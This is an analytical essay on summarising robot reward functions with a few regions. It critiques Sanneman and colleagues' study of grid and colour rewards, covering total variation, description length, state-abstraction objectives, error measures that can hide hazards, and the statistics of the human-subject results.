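Suppose the reward were the square root of the blue value. It rises so steeply near 0 that it has no finite K, and keeping the error within 0.05 would take 100 equal regions. But its total variation is only 1, so ten well-placed regions are enough, the same number as for a straight slope.

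The continuous colour reward also has a total variation of 1. The eight-bin reward has a total variation of 6.75, about 3.4 times its range from −1 to 1. If the same eight rewards were sorted in descending order along the scale, their total variation would be 2, equal to the range. The sorted reward would still have seven jumps, but one threshold would remove 80% of its variance, slightly more than for the continuous reward. The study's eight-bin reward is therefore hard to summarise with a few thresholds because it repeatedly rises and falls, and the jumps alone would not make it so.

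A jump in the reward can be hard to find but easy to explain. In *Learning to Scaffold the Development of Robotic Manipulation Skills* (2019), a robot learns where to place a fixture that helps it insert a peg into a hole. If the fixture lines up with the edge of the hole, the robot can insert the peg and earn a high reward. If the fixture is slightly further over, it blocks the hole and the reward is zero. Search methods for such problems usually assume that nearby placements earn similar rewards, so the paper proposes a method that doesn't rely on this assumption. But a person who already knows the task can explain the jump by saying that the fixture shouldn't cover the hole.

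Someone who needs exact values would find the eight-bin reward easier to summarise than the continuous one. Eight regions reproduce the eight-bin reward exactly but leave 1.6% of the continuous reward's variance unexplained.

### Three properties that the random grid combines

The random grid differs from the Manhattan grid in three ways. Its neighbouring cells differ more, it has 25 distinct rewards instead of seven, and no rule predicts which reward is where. These properties can come apart, as a few invented grids show:

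| Grid | Distinct rewards | Average difference between neighbours | Bits for an exact summary | Rule for locating rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 7 | 0.33 | 2.54 | Distance from (1,3) |
| Shuffled Manhattan | 7 | About 0.55 | 2.54 | None |
| Chequerboard of +1 and −1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Alternate cells |
| Ramp from −1 to 1, row by row | 25 | 0.25 | 4.64 | Count along the rows |
| Random | 25 | About 0.67 | 4.64 | None |

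The chequerboard is as discontinuous as a grid with this range can be, because every move takes the robot from one extreme of the reward to the other. It also has the shortest exact summary in the table, and it is easy to picture for anyone who has seen a chessboard. The ramp has smaller jumps on average than the Manhattan grid, but an exact summary of it takes as many bits as one of the random grid. The number of bits doesn't depend on the size of the jumps or on whether the grid follows a rule.

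The lack of a rule makes a reward hardest to summarize when regions have to follow the layout of the grid. A single straight cut between two columns can remove 39% of the Manhattan grid's variance. On a shuffled grid, the same cut would remove about 4% on average. More generally, n regions fixed before the shuffle remove an average of (n − 1)/24 of the variance, whatever their shapes, so even eight regions would remove only 29% on average. A map of a patternless reward has to follow the individual rewards closely, because a cell's rough location is almost no help in predicting its value.

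So the comparison between the study's two grids can't isolate the effect of discontinuity. The result for the discontinuous grid also comes from a single random arrangement, which Sanneman and colleagues' code reproduces from a fixed seed. In the colour comparison, going from the continuous reward to the eight-bin one adds jumps and removes the simple rule, but it also reduces the number of distinct rewards, which should make an exact summary easier.

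Comparing the Manhattan grid with a shuffled version of itself would be more informative than comparing it with a chequerboard, which also has a different number of distinct rewards. The Manhattan grid and its shuffled version have the same rewards, and their best summaries of any given complexity have the same distortion. If people understood one better than the other, the cause would have to be the arrangement.

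### Measures that charge for location

Some measures do account for how hard it is to describe where the regions are. The simplest counts the runs (unbroken stretches of one region) along a scale, which gives two for the single blue threshold and six for the value-based grouping. On a grid, the equivalent is the number of pairs of neighbouring cells that lie in different regions. A designer could favour regions that are easier to draw by adding a penalty to the objective for each run or each such pair.

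Description length is more general. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) applied it to decision trees, which sort cases using a series of questions such as "is blue above 0.625?". By this measure, the best theory minimises the total number of bits needed to state the theory and then to state the data with its help. A more detailed tree takes more bits to state but leaves smaller errors to correct.

One way to do this calculation for the colour regions is to start with the code for a tree's shape in *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, which uses one bit for each question and one for each endpoint. A tree with two endpoints has one question, so its shape takes 3 bits, while a tree with six endpoints has five questions and takes 11. If each threshold is one of the seven boundaries between bins, specifying it takes 2.8 bits, and each endpoint needs another bit to say which of the two regions it belongs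 to. In total, the single threshold (the two-endpoint tree) takes about 8 bits and the value-based grouping (the six-endpoint tree) takes about 31.

The extra 23 bits can still be worthwhile, because the value-based grouping leaves 20% of the variance instead of 63%. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, correcting them takes ½ log₂(0.63/0.20) ≈ 0.8 fewer bits per colour. The longer description therefore makes up for its extra length after about 29 colours and saves roughly 76 bits over all 122. By this measure, someone who has to judge only a few colours should get the single threshold, and someone who will use the summary constantly should get all five.

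These numbers depend on the code, and Quinlan and Rivest point out that the choice of code reflects what the user considers likely beforehand. If the speaker and listener both know the eight bins, the speaker can describe any division into two regions with one bit per bin, or 8 bits. The value-based grouping then takes no more bits than the single threshold. A person looking at colour patches doesn't know the bins, so the longer code is closer to her situation.

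Researchers also use description length to choose regions automatically. *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees* (2024) uses it to choose a tree's structure together with the number of histogram bins at each endpoint, so neither has to be tuned by repeated testing. Yang, Baratchi and van Leeuwen (2020) apply the principle to two-dimensional data in *Unsupervised Discretization by Two-dimensional MDL-based Histogram*. They criticise methods that divide one dimension at a time, because the resulting rectangles can miss how the two dimensions depend on each other. The dimensions depend on each other in the better half of the Manhattan grid, which is a diamond cut off at the grid's edge. A speaker limited to rectangles would need three to describe it, instead of the single phrase "within two moves of (1,3)".

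A border is easiest to summarize when the person already has a word for it. The border between hitting a pedestrian and just missing one is extremely complicated when described by the positions and speeds of everything near a car. But a passenger needs only the word "collision" to understand where the car's reward drops.

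## How the choice of objective shapes the regions

A summary of a driving reward is more useful to a passenger if it gives collisions their own region. The bottleneck will form that region only if the designer trains it to predict something that collisions affect, because the regions keep only information that helps predict the chosen target. The choice of target, called the training objective, therefore limits what a person can learn from the summary.

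### The objectives in the study

Sanneman and colleagues built maps for wrong targets as well as for the true reward, so that equally complex maps would differ in distortion. On the grids, the targets were the true reward, the cell's x coordinate and its y coordinate. For the colours, they were the continuous blue reward, the eight-bin blue reward and the amount of red. With three targets and five levels of complexity, each reward had 15 possible summaries. The researchers coloured each region by its average true reward, so even a map built for a wrong target showed correct averages.

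The regions were vertical strips when the target was the x coordinate and horizontal strips when it was the y coordinate. Neither target can produce more than five regions, because each coordinate has only five values.

Red was the least useful target. With red as the target, two regions separated redder colours from less red ones, and their average blue values were 0.43 and 0.47. A split with averages that close can reduce the variance in the blue reward by at most 0.0004, which would be about half a per cent of the total if the blue values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Adding more red-based regions barely changed the distortion.

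The eight-bin target also worked badly for the continuous blue reward, although both depend only on blue. At high complexity, two of its regions had average blue values of 0.17 and 0.18, so separating them added complexity but gave a person little information about the reward. Both averages fall inside the second bin, which runs from 0.125 to 0.25, so the two regions can't each be a whole bin. Merging the first and third bins could produce such a pair, because with evenly spread colours the merged region would average 0.19, the same as the second bin alone.

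The mismatch is worst when there are few regions. With evenly spread colours, separating the bins with negative rewards from the rest removes 80% of the eight-bin reward's variance but only 8% of the continuous reward's. Using a threshold at 0.5 instead removes 75% of the continuous reward's variance but only 5% of the eight-bin reward's. With eight regions, the mismatch disappears because eight equal bins suit both rewards.

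### When the wrong objective still helps

Vertical strips are a poor way to summarise the Manhattan grid, but they aren't useless. The reward in each cell is

R = 1 − 0.33(|x − 1| + |y − 3|)

|x − 1| takes the values 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 across the five columns, and |y − 3| takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1 down the five rows. Each set of values has a variance of 1.04. Each column is paired with each row once, so the variances add, and the reward's variance is 0.33² × 2.08 = 0.227. A strip fixes the column and averages over the rows. This removes the variance between columns, which is exactly half the total, and leaves a distortion of 0.113.

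Five equal strips have a complexity of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The best five regions for the true reward have a slightly lower complexity, 2.28 bits, and remove 97% of the variance. The strips' average rewards are 0.21, 0.54, 0.21, −0.12 and −0.45, so merging the first and third strips would save 0.4 bits without increasing the distortion.

On a randomly arranged grid, each strip is a random sample of five of the 25 cells. If the rewards have variance σ², the average of such a sample has variance

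(σ²/5) × (25 − 5)/(25 − 1) = σ²/6

so the strips remove one sixth of the variance on average, which matches the earlier formula, (n − 1)/24, for five regions. A single arrangement can be well above or below this. In about nine cases out of ten, the share should be between roughly 3% and 36%.

The strips do well on the Manhattan grid because its reward is the sum of a column part and a row part, so continuity does not explain the whole difference between a half and a sixth. The strips still remove exactly half the variance when the columns are put in the order 1, 4, 0, 3, 2, which raises the largest difference between neighbours from 0.33 to 0.99.

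Continuity matters more when the regions are compact. Suppose the designer ignores the reward and divides the grid into four blocks by cutting once after the second column and once after the second row. The blocks have a complexity of 1.94 bits. The next table compares the share of variance that the strips and the blocks remove on several grids.

| Grid | Five vertical strips | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|
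| Manhattan | 50% | 65% |
| Manhattan with its columns reordered | 50% | 39% |
| Ramp from −1 to 1, row by row | 4% | 75% |
| Chequerboard of +1 and −1 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Random arrangement, on average | 17% | 13% |

The ramp is the most continuous grid in the table by average difference, but vertical strips give almost no information about its reward, which changes mostly from row to row. Horizontal strips would remove the other 96%. The blocks work well on both the ramp and the original Manhattan grid because cells close together in every direction have similar rewards. So a continuous reward helps a designer who has chosen the wrong target only if the target groups nearby cells or varies in the same direction as the reward.

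The blue reward is smooth, but its continuity doesn't help someone who wrongly targets red, because colours with the same amount of red can have any amount of blue.

### Reward, action, value or model

A designer might have good reasons to choose a target other than the reward. Someone who only wants to stay out of a robot's way needs to know where it will go, and the robot can move in opposite directions from two cells with equal rewards. On the Manhattan grid, cells (0,3) and (2,3) both have a reward of 0.67, but a robot heading for the peak moves right from one and left from the other.

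Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified the alternatives in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), a paper about summaries that learning agents use themselves. They ordered abstractions by what the states in a region must have in common. The loosest class requires only that the same action be best in all of them. The next also requires that action to have the same long-run value, or expected total of future reward, in each state. A stricter class requires the long-run value of every action to match. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) states this condition formally, allowing two states to share a region only if Q*(s,a) = Q*(s′,a) for every action a, where Q*(s,a) is the expected total of future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A still stricter class requires the values to match under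 other policies as well as the best one. The strictest requires each action to earn the same reward in every state of a region and to have the same chance of leading to each region.

To see what these conditions mean in practice, suppose a robot on the Manhattan grid can move one cell in any direction or stay where it is, with a discount rate of 0.9. Moving into a wall leaves it in place. Its best plan is to go to the peak and stay there. If it always moves sideways first when two moves are equally good, each condition gives the following regions:

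| What the cells in a region share | Regions | Complexity (bits) | Reward variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 5 | 1.65 | 37% |
| Reward | 7 | 2.54 | 100% |
| Best action and its long-run value | 15 | 3.65 | 100% |
| Long-run value of every action | 24 | 4.56 | 100% |
| Reward and where each action leads | 25 | 4.64 | 100% |

The five regions for the best action are enough to predict every step the robot takes, and a person could remember them as "go to column 1, then to the peak". They are much less useful for predicting the reward, because one region contains 15 cells whose rewards range from −0.98 to 0.67.

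Under the strictest objectives, almost no cells merge. Only one pair, (2,1) and (3,2), agrees on the long-run value of all five actions, and even they differ in where their actions lead. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstractions fail in this way wherever no two situations are exactly alike, and they study approximate versions that merge sufficiently similar states. This kind of tolerance also makes continuity useful, because neighbouring cells can then share a region if their values are close.

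Strict conditions can produce few regions. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* includes a construction with two actions, each with a long-run value of 0 or 1, so four regions are enough however many states there are.

Li, Walsh and Littman examined Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The method still finds the best policy if the states in a region agree on the value of every action. Under the loosest condition, where they agree only on which action is best, it can settle on a worse policy because the region mixes states that are close to a large reward with states that are far from it, and an agent deciding whether to enter can't tell them apart. Similarly, a person with a map of best actions can follow the robot's route but can't tell how much the robot would lose by taking another one.

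A map of best actions is also the least affected by jumps in the reward. With five actions, it needs at most five regions, even on the random grid, although those regions may be scattered.

Long-run value can also be smoother than the reward. If the robot can always step from a cell s to its neighbour s′, the value of s is at least R(s) + 0.9V(s′). With rewards between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the values of two neighbours can differ by at most 2. That difference is as large as the reward's whole range but only a fifth of the highest possible value. This bound depends on the robot being able to move freely. In Harder and Peitz's example, where the agent can't choose its direction, a smooth reward produces a value that changes sharply.

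Designers can also choose targets that leave out the current reward. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Abstraction*, describe a hiker camped east of a river. "West of the river" is a natural region because the places in it are well connected to each other and poorly connected to the other side. The region remains useful if the camp moves, because it depends on the layout, not the goal. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* proposes abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks. Someone who works with a robot on many jobs might prefer this kind of abstraction, though it would be worse at predicting the reward for any one job.

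The same choice arises when a designer decides which features to leave out. Jong and Stone test whether the policy needs a feature, whereas the earlier work they describe ignores a feature only if the states share a one-step model. In the example above, a robot to the right of column 1 moves left in every row, so the row is irrelevant there under the policy test, but a person still needs it to know the reward in those cells.

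### Compressing an expert's behaviour

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, used the bottleneck to compress behaviour. In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert does. They asked how few regions the agent could use, and wrote the objective as

number of regions + β × (the expert's long-run value − the agent's long-run value)

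averaged over the states the expert visits. Here a higher β puts more weight on performance. They knew of no efficient way to minimise this directly, so they replaced it with a version of the deterministic bottleneck. The entropy of the regions stands in for their number. The lost value is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choice of actions in a state and the average choice in its region.

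A function of the new objective is provably an upper bound on the original, so lowering the new objective limits how bad the result can be. The bound is loose, however, and the part that covers performance gives no guarantee once the average divergence reaches one half.

The DIBS algorithm assigns states to regions at random and then repeats the steps of Strouse and Schwab's algorithm. DIBS groups states by how the expert acts in them instead of by their rewards, and a region's size depends on how often the expert visits it.

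The experiment uses Four Rooms, an 11×11 grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns +1 for reaching the top right, and every other move earns 0. Moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time. The expert follows the best policy but acts at random 5% of the time, so it has some chance of taking every action in every state, which keeps the divergence finite.

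Over 500 runs, a β of 0 gave a single region on average, and the agent's long-run value was about 0.45 below the expert's. Two regions were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's, if the agent could choose randomly between actions within a region. When β was about 1 or higher, the agent matched the expert. The example maps have four, five and nine regions, and each map was enough to solve the task. In the four-region map, the regions correspond roughly to the directions of movement.

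The reward in Four Rooms has only two values and jumps from one to the other at the goal, so a summary built to predict it would also need only two regions, one for reaching the goal and one for everything else. That summary would show a person what the agent is trying to reach, but it wouldn't help her predict the agent's route from the start. Two regions built to predict the expert's actions can guide an agent almost all the way to the goal, but they don't show where the reward is.

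Abel and colleagues considered using one region for each best action but rejected the idea because it isn't possible if the expert acts partly at random, it makes learning harder, and it doesn't let a designer trade some performance for a shorter summary.

They also built a neural-network version for the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained the network to reproduce the expert's actions from a compressed version of the screen. When they reconstructed the screen from this compressed version, the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks were preserved at high β, and the reconstructions were poorer at low β. Even the best agents scored below the expert, which they suspect was because the compressed version was too small.

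### Which errors count

Even with the reward as the target, a designer has to choose how to measure errors. Take a map of 100 cells that are all worth 0 except for one hazard worth −1. Merging everything into one region gives an average reward of −0.01. The summary is wrong by 0.01 in 99 cells and by 0.99 in the other, so the mean squared error is

(99 × 0.01² + 0.99²)/100 = 0.0099

By this measure the map is almost perfect, yet it hides the one cell that a person needs to avoid.

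Giving the hazard its own region adds only 0.08 bits of complexity, so an objective that penalises bits would often keep it. A limit on the number of regions is more dangerous. Suppose the hazard is in the left half of the map and every cell in the right half is worth 0.4. With two regions, separating the halves leaves a mean squared error of 0.0098, while isolating the hazard leaves 0.0396. Minimising the error therefore merges the hazard with other cells, as it would for any difference between the halves above about 0.2.

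Minimizing the worst-case error instead favors making the hazard its own region. If each region is assigned the value halfway between its highest and lowest rewards, the largest error is 0.2 with that division and 0.5 when the regions are the two halves. But the worst-case error does not depend on how many cells are wrong. With a single region, minimizing it would mean assigning −0.3 to the whole map, which would make 99 harmless cells look dangerous.

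Regret is the reward an agent or person loses by acting on the summary instead of the true reward. Suppose someone uses the merged map to plan a robot's route between opposite corners of the 10×10 grid. All 48,620 shortest routes look equally good, so she picks one at random. If the hazard is in the fifth column and fifth row from the start, 36% of the routes cross it, and her expected regret is 0.36. If it is in one of the corners she isn't using, only one route crosses it and the expected regret is close to zero. The mean squared error is 0.0099 in both cases.

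A summary with more distortion can even lead to less regret. Suppose a robot crosses the Manhattan grid from (0,0) to (4,4) by a shortest path. The best paths go through the peak and collect a total reward of 2.40. A person using the five vertical strips would send the robot straight to column 1, where the average reward is highest, and keep it there as long as possible. That path passes through the peak, so her regret is zero.

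The best two regions for the true reward remove 68% of the variance, compared with 50% for the strips. But a path through (1,2), (2,2) and (2,3) looks just as good on that map as a path through the peak, because each can include five cells from the better region. The path that misses the peak collects 1.74, a regret of 0.66. The strips do better on this task partly because their best column happens to contain the peak.

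Merging cells is less likely to hide a hazard when the reward is continuous. If the reward can change by at most 0.25 per step, the four neighbours of a cell worth −1 must be worth −0.75 or less, the eight cells two steps away −0.5 or less, and the 12 cells three steps away −0.25 or less. Merging the whole map would then leave a mean squared error of about 0.048, nearly five times as much as when all the other cells are worth 0. Mean squared error is therefore a safer measure for continuous rewards than for rewards with narrow pits, such as the collision penalties in driving.

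The objective also sets how much each state counts. Sanneman and colleagues gave all cells equal weight, while Abel and colleagues weighted states by how often the expert visits them. A competent expert rarely enters a hazard, so weighting by visits can give the hazard almost no weight in the objective. That may do little harm to an agent that copies the expert closely, but it matters more to a person who might steer the robot herself or block its usual route.

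### Who chooses the objective

The designer usually chooses the objective, and the finished map need not show which one was used. A person who sees five vertical strips could reasonably conclude that the reward doesn't depend on the row, even though the row accounts for half the variance. If she saw the two red-based regions, with averages of 0.43 and 0.47, she might conclude that the reward hardly varies, when it runs from 0 to 1. The averages are correct in both cases, so checking them wouldn't expose the mistake.

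Labelling each region with its range as well as its average would help. The label on the merged hazard map would read "average −0.01, lowest −1". This would prompt the person to ask for more detail, although it wouldn't show where the hazard is. The label on the strip with an average of 0.54 would give a range from 0.01 to 1.00, so the person could see that the column alone doesn't determine the reward.

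A designer can also choose the wrong objective by accident. Sanneman and colleagues built their reward-optimal regions from the true reward, and they acknowledge in the preprint that distortion would be higher without it. If a designer is mistaken about the reward, a summary built to match that mistaken reward has the wrong objective. A map coloured with averages from the same reward would not show the error.

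The most useful objective depends on what the person has to do. A pedestrian near a delivery robot might benefit most from a map of its likely movements, and a safety inspector from one that limits the worst-case error. An engineer correcting the reward needs the reward values themselves. One map with a few regions is unlikely to suit all three, particularly if the reward has narrow pits that barely affect its average.

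## What people understood from summaries of each kind of reward

Sanneman and colleagues tested two predictions with people. The first was that a person understands a reward better when her map of it has less distortion, and the second was that a more complex map takes more mental effort to use. They made their claim about continuous rewards afterwards, when they compared how closely the results for each kind of reward followed the first prediction.

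### The two surveys

The researchers ran one online survey about the grids and another about the colours, and recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 the colour survey. The researchers excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey for failing attention checks or leaving answers incomplete, which left 45 participants in each. The grid survey paid $7 and the colour survey $10, with a $20 bonus for the best performers.

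Participants first saw example maps with correct answers. Each then answered questions about one continuous and one discontinuous reward, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. For each reward, a participant saw one of the 15 possible maps, and nobody saw the same map twice. (In the version that Sanneman and colleagues published in 2024, the description of the procedure lists the colour objectives under the grids and the coordinate objectives under the colours. The preprint's description agrees with the plots in both versions.)

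The researchers chose the sample size to get at least three people per map, which is very few for judging any single map. Three of the 15 maps may also have been identical. If the simplest map for every objective had one region, those three were all blank, and about nine people per reward had only an overall average to go on.

Every map was a heat map with a key to its values, and it stayed on the page beside the questions. On the grids, the heat map had the same layout as the task. In the colour survey, the heat map was more awkward to use because it covered a chart of all the colours, while the task used a separate grid with a colour in each square. To judge one square, a participant had to find its colour in the chart, find the same position on the heat map and look up the value in the key, then repeat this for the other squares they were considering.

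### Scoring a ranking

In the feature ranking test, participants put squares or colours "in order of importance" and could give several the same rank. On the grids they ranked all 25 squares. The score compares the person's set of pairwise comparisons, W_H, with the true set, W_GT:

FR = (comparisons in both sets) / (comparisons in either set)

Suppose the true order is A, then B, then C. A person who puts A first and ties B with C makes two correct comparisons and misses a third, so she scores 2/3. If she puts C ahead of B instead, she makes two correct comparisons and one wrong one, and still misses the correct comparison of B with C, so she scores 2/4. A wrong order therefore lowers the score more than a tie does.

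"Importance" seems to mean distance from zero. The sample answer that participants saw ties squares worth −1 and +1 for first place and puts squares worth 0 last. The definition also compares the magnitudes of the weights. So a person could get a perfect score without knowing which squares the robot seeks and which it avoids.

This makes the eight-bin colour reward less discontinuous for the purposes of the test. Its largest jump, from 1 to −1, disappears because the bins on either side are equally important, and the jump from 0.5 to −0.5 disappears for the same reason. The rises and falls along the blue scale add up to 2.75 when measured by importance, instead of 6.75. The continuous colour reward is never negative, so its order is the same whether measured by importance or by reward.

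### Scoring a path and measuring effort

In the best demonstration test, participants had to draw a shortest path between a start and a goal. The score compares its true reward with the best and worst possible:

BD = 1 − (best − person's) / (best − worst)

On the Manhattan grid, the best path from (0,0) to (4,4) collects 2.40 and the worst −3.54. A path that narrowly misses the peak and collects 1.74 scores 1 − 0.66/5.94 = 0.89.

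Both tests came from earlier work described in Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023). She proposed four measures of how well a person's reward function matches an agent's, tried them on people, and used factor analysis to see which measures varied together. She found two components, feature alignment (agreement about the features and their weights) and policy alignment (agreement about what to do). The feature ranking test measures feature alignment and the best demonstration test measures policy alignment, so a map could improve one score more than the other.

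Participants rated their workload by answering the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index, each on a 21-point scale from "very low" to "very high". They also rated seven statements about the map, including one that said they found working with the regions confusing. The paper doesn't report those ratings, which would be direct evidence about whether continuous rewards give more natural explanations.

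### The results

The researchers used Spearman correlations, which depend only on rank order. A value of −1 means the score falls every time distortion rises, and 0 means no consistent trend.

| | Manhattan grid | Random grid | Continuous colour | Eight-bin colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking and distortion | −0.97 | −0.83 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Best demonstration and distortion | −0.63 | −0.68 | Not significant | Not significant |
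| Workload and complexity | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.53 | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Correlations without a p-value beside them are significant at p < 0.001, except for the two marked otherwise. Neither colour workload result reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and the evidence may be weaker than it looks. With 45 people, a two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24, so the published ones seem to be one-sided. The p-value for the Manhattan grid, however, fits a two-sided test.

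The researchers then pooled both rewards in each survey and fitted linear mixed-effects models. These are straight lines that allow each participant a different starting level, in case someone reports high workload whatever she sees. For the grids, where D is distortion and C is complexity in bits, the lines were:

- Feature ranking = 0.35 − 0.92D
- Best demonstration = 1.02 − 2.19D
- Workload = 79.8 + 33.5C

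All three slopes were significant at p < 0.001. For a reward with the Manhattan grid's variance, replacing a blank map with an exact one raises the predicted feature ranking score from 0.14 to 0.35 and the predicted best demonstration score from 0.52 to about 1. It also raises the predicted workload from 80 to 165. The paper doesn't explain the workload scale, but the numbers would fit a sum of six ratings, each from 0 to 100.

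For the colours, the slopes were −0.70 for feature ranking and 39.4 for workload, both significant at p < 0.05. The slope for best demonstration was −1.11 (p = 0.12). The predicted workload for a blank map was 156, nearly twice the figure for the grids, as one would expect if looking up each colour was itself hard work.

These results support the first prediction well on the grids and partially on the colours. The evidence for the second prediction comes mainly from the pooled models.

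### Comparing the correlations

Sanneman and colleagues based their claim about continuous rewards on the first row of the table, where the correlation is stronger for the continuous reward in both surveys. They didn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

A rough test is possible from the published numbers. Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), turns each correlation into a quantity whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of people. For −0.97 and −0.83 the sizes become 2.09 and 1.19. With 45 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/42) = 0.22, so

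z = (2.09 − 1.19)/0.22 ≈ 4.1

If the true correlations were equal, a z beyond 2 in either direction would occur about one time in 20. Here are the results for every pair that the paper allows:

| Comparison | z | Stronger correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grids, feature ranking | 4.1 | Continuous |
| Grids, best demonstration | 0.4 | Discontinuous |
| Grids, workload | 1.6 | Discontinuous |
| Colours, feature ranking | 0.4 | Continuous |
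| Colours, workload | 0.3 | Continuous |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. The colour difference that the researchers cite alongside it could easily be noise. A study would need about 2,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

The test assumes that the two correlations come from independent groups, but in each survey the same 45 people produced both. Correcting for this would require the raw answers. The test also counts each participant as separate evidence about distortion, though about three people shared each map. Counting the 15 maps instead of the 45 people lowers the first z to about 2.2. Spearman correlations near 1 vary somewhat more than the formula assumes, which would lower it further. The grids probably differ, but the evidence is weaker than a z of 4 implies.

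### A tighter link isn't better understanding

Even if we were certain that the correlations differed, that wouldn't show that people understood the continuous reward better. Suppose four people see maps of one reward, in order of rising distortion, and score 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37. Four others see maps of another reward, in the same order, and score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The first correlation is −1 and the second is −0.8, but everyone in the second group understood more than anyone in the first.

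A tight correlation shows that distortion predicts people's scores well, which is useful to a designer because she can compute distortion without recruiting anyone. On the Manhattan grid, she could choose between two maps by their distortion and be fairly confident that people would rank the squares better with her choice. She would be wrong more often on the random grid.

Finding out whether people understood one reward better would require comparing scores for maps of similar quality. The paper doesn't give average scores for each reward, and its pooled models have no term for reward type, so they can't be used to detect a difference in level or slope between the rewards. In the plots, the highest feature ranking scores are around 0.4 on both grids, which doesn't suggest a large gap.

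The workload results might be better evidence of whether continuous rewards are easier to summarise, though the researchers don't use them for this. Extra complexity was associated with extra effort on the random grid, but only weakly on the Manhattan grid. That would make sense if new regions form rings around the peak on the Manhattan grid, but add scattered patches to keep track of on the random grid. However, a z of 1.6 is weak evidence, and the colours show no such pattern.

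Sanneman and colleagues also warn in the published version that the relationship may not be linear, because a map that is too simple could be hard to interpret and so raise workload. If that happened on the Manhattan grid, workload would be high for both the simplest and the most complex maps, and the correlation of 0.23 would understate the effect of complexity.

### What an error-free reader would score

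Part of the difference between the grids could come from the scoring formula. The next table shows the score someone would get by reading a map of the Manhattan grid without mistakes, both when the true ranking is by reward and when it is by importance, meaning the reward's distance from zero.

| Map | Distortion | Score by reward | Score by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.227 | 0 | 0 |
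| Two vertical strips | 0.139 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Five vertical strips | 0.113 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Best two regions | 0.072 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Best three regions | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Seven regions | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For example, the best two regions have 11 and 14 cells, so the reader can make 11 × 14 = 154 comparisons between them, all of them correct by reward. The exact grid has 300 pairs of cells, of which 47 are tied, so it allows 253 comparisons. The reader's score is 154/253 = 0.61.

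In both columns, the score rises whenever distortion falls, so if participants read these six maps without error, the correlation would be −1. The observed −0.97 therefore means that participants on the Manhattan grid copied their maps into the answer boxes with very few mistakes.

On the random grid, even error-free readers might not produce −1. Suppose two vertical strips remove 12% of the variance there and five horizontal strips remove 10%. The two-strip map has less distortion, but it allows only 150 comparisons between cells in different strips, while the five-strip map allows 250. If the rewards roughly follow a bell curve, a perfect reader would score about 0.30 with two strips and 0.39 with five. On the Manhattan grid, by contrast, the two directions predict the reward equally well, so five columns and five rows have the same distortion and score.

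Some of the gap between −0.97 and −0.83 could therefore exist even if everyone read both grids perfectly. The researchers could check this with their released code by scoring a simulated perfect reader on each of the 15 random-grid maps. If the simulated correlation were also near −0.83, the gap would come from the maps and the formula, not from how well people understood the grids.

The number of distinct rewards also affects the highest score a reader can reach. A map with seven regions reproduces the Manhattan grid exactly, including ties, so a careful reader can score 1. The random grid has no ties, and a map with eight regions of three or four cells leaves 27 pairs unordered, so even a perfect reader can score at most 273/300 = 0.91.

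The scores are surprisingly low by comparison. The fitted average at zero distortion is 0.35, although exact copying should score 1, and people who made enough mistakes to average 0.35 would be unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.97. The scoring may have used a larger denominator than the published formula. For example, dividing by all 600 ordered pairs of cells would give an exact ranking of the Manhattan grid a score of 253/600 = 0.42, close to the highest scores in the plot. A mismatch between the answers and the answer key could also lower the scores, because someone who ranked an exact map by reward would get only 0.49 against a key that ranks by importance. Either would change the fitted slopes, though a different denominator would probably have little effect on the correlations.

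### Lucky paths

The best demonstration test is easier to pass by guessing. On the Manhattan grid, 16 of the 70 shortest paths from (0,0) to (4,4) go through the peak, and all 16 are optimal. Picking one of the 70 at random gives an average score of 0.71 and a 23% chance of a perfect score. For paths between the other two corners, the average is 0.80 and the chance of a perfect score is 57%, because the peak lies near the start.

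Guessing earns 0.50 on average on random grids. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best path into the worst, and a reversed grid is as likely as the original, so the average can't lean towards either the best or the worst path. The result on any single random grid will differ from this average.

People therefore have an advantage on the continuous grid in this test that doesn't depend on understanding. Distortion predicted path scores slightly less well there than on the random grid, perhaps because people with bad maps could still do quite well. But real guesses aren't spread evenly over the 70 paths. Someone who follows an edge of the Manhattan grid from (0,0) to (4,4) scores 0.89 along one edge and 0 along the other, which would add a lot of noise to the scores for blank maps.

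Sanneman and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation in the colour survey to guessing, since some people with uninformative maps found the best path. On the eight-bin reward, some found it using maps with a distortion of over 0.4. A blank map would have a distortion of about 0.46 if the blue values were evenly spread. The researchers also point to the separate display, which required participants to translate colours into values before they could plan a path. The published version adds that similar colours were hard to tell apart.

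Drawing a good path also requires a person to add up the rewards along several routes and compare them. The researchers say this extra step is the likely reason distortion correlated less strongly with best demonstration than with feature ranking on both grids. They note that path-based measures were also weaker in the earlier validation work.

### Other differences between the colour rewards

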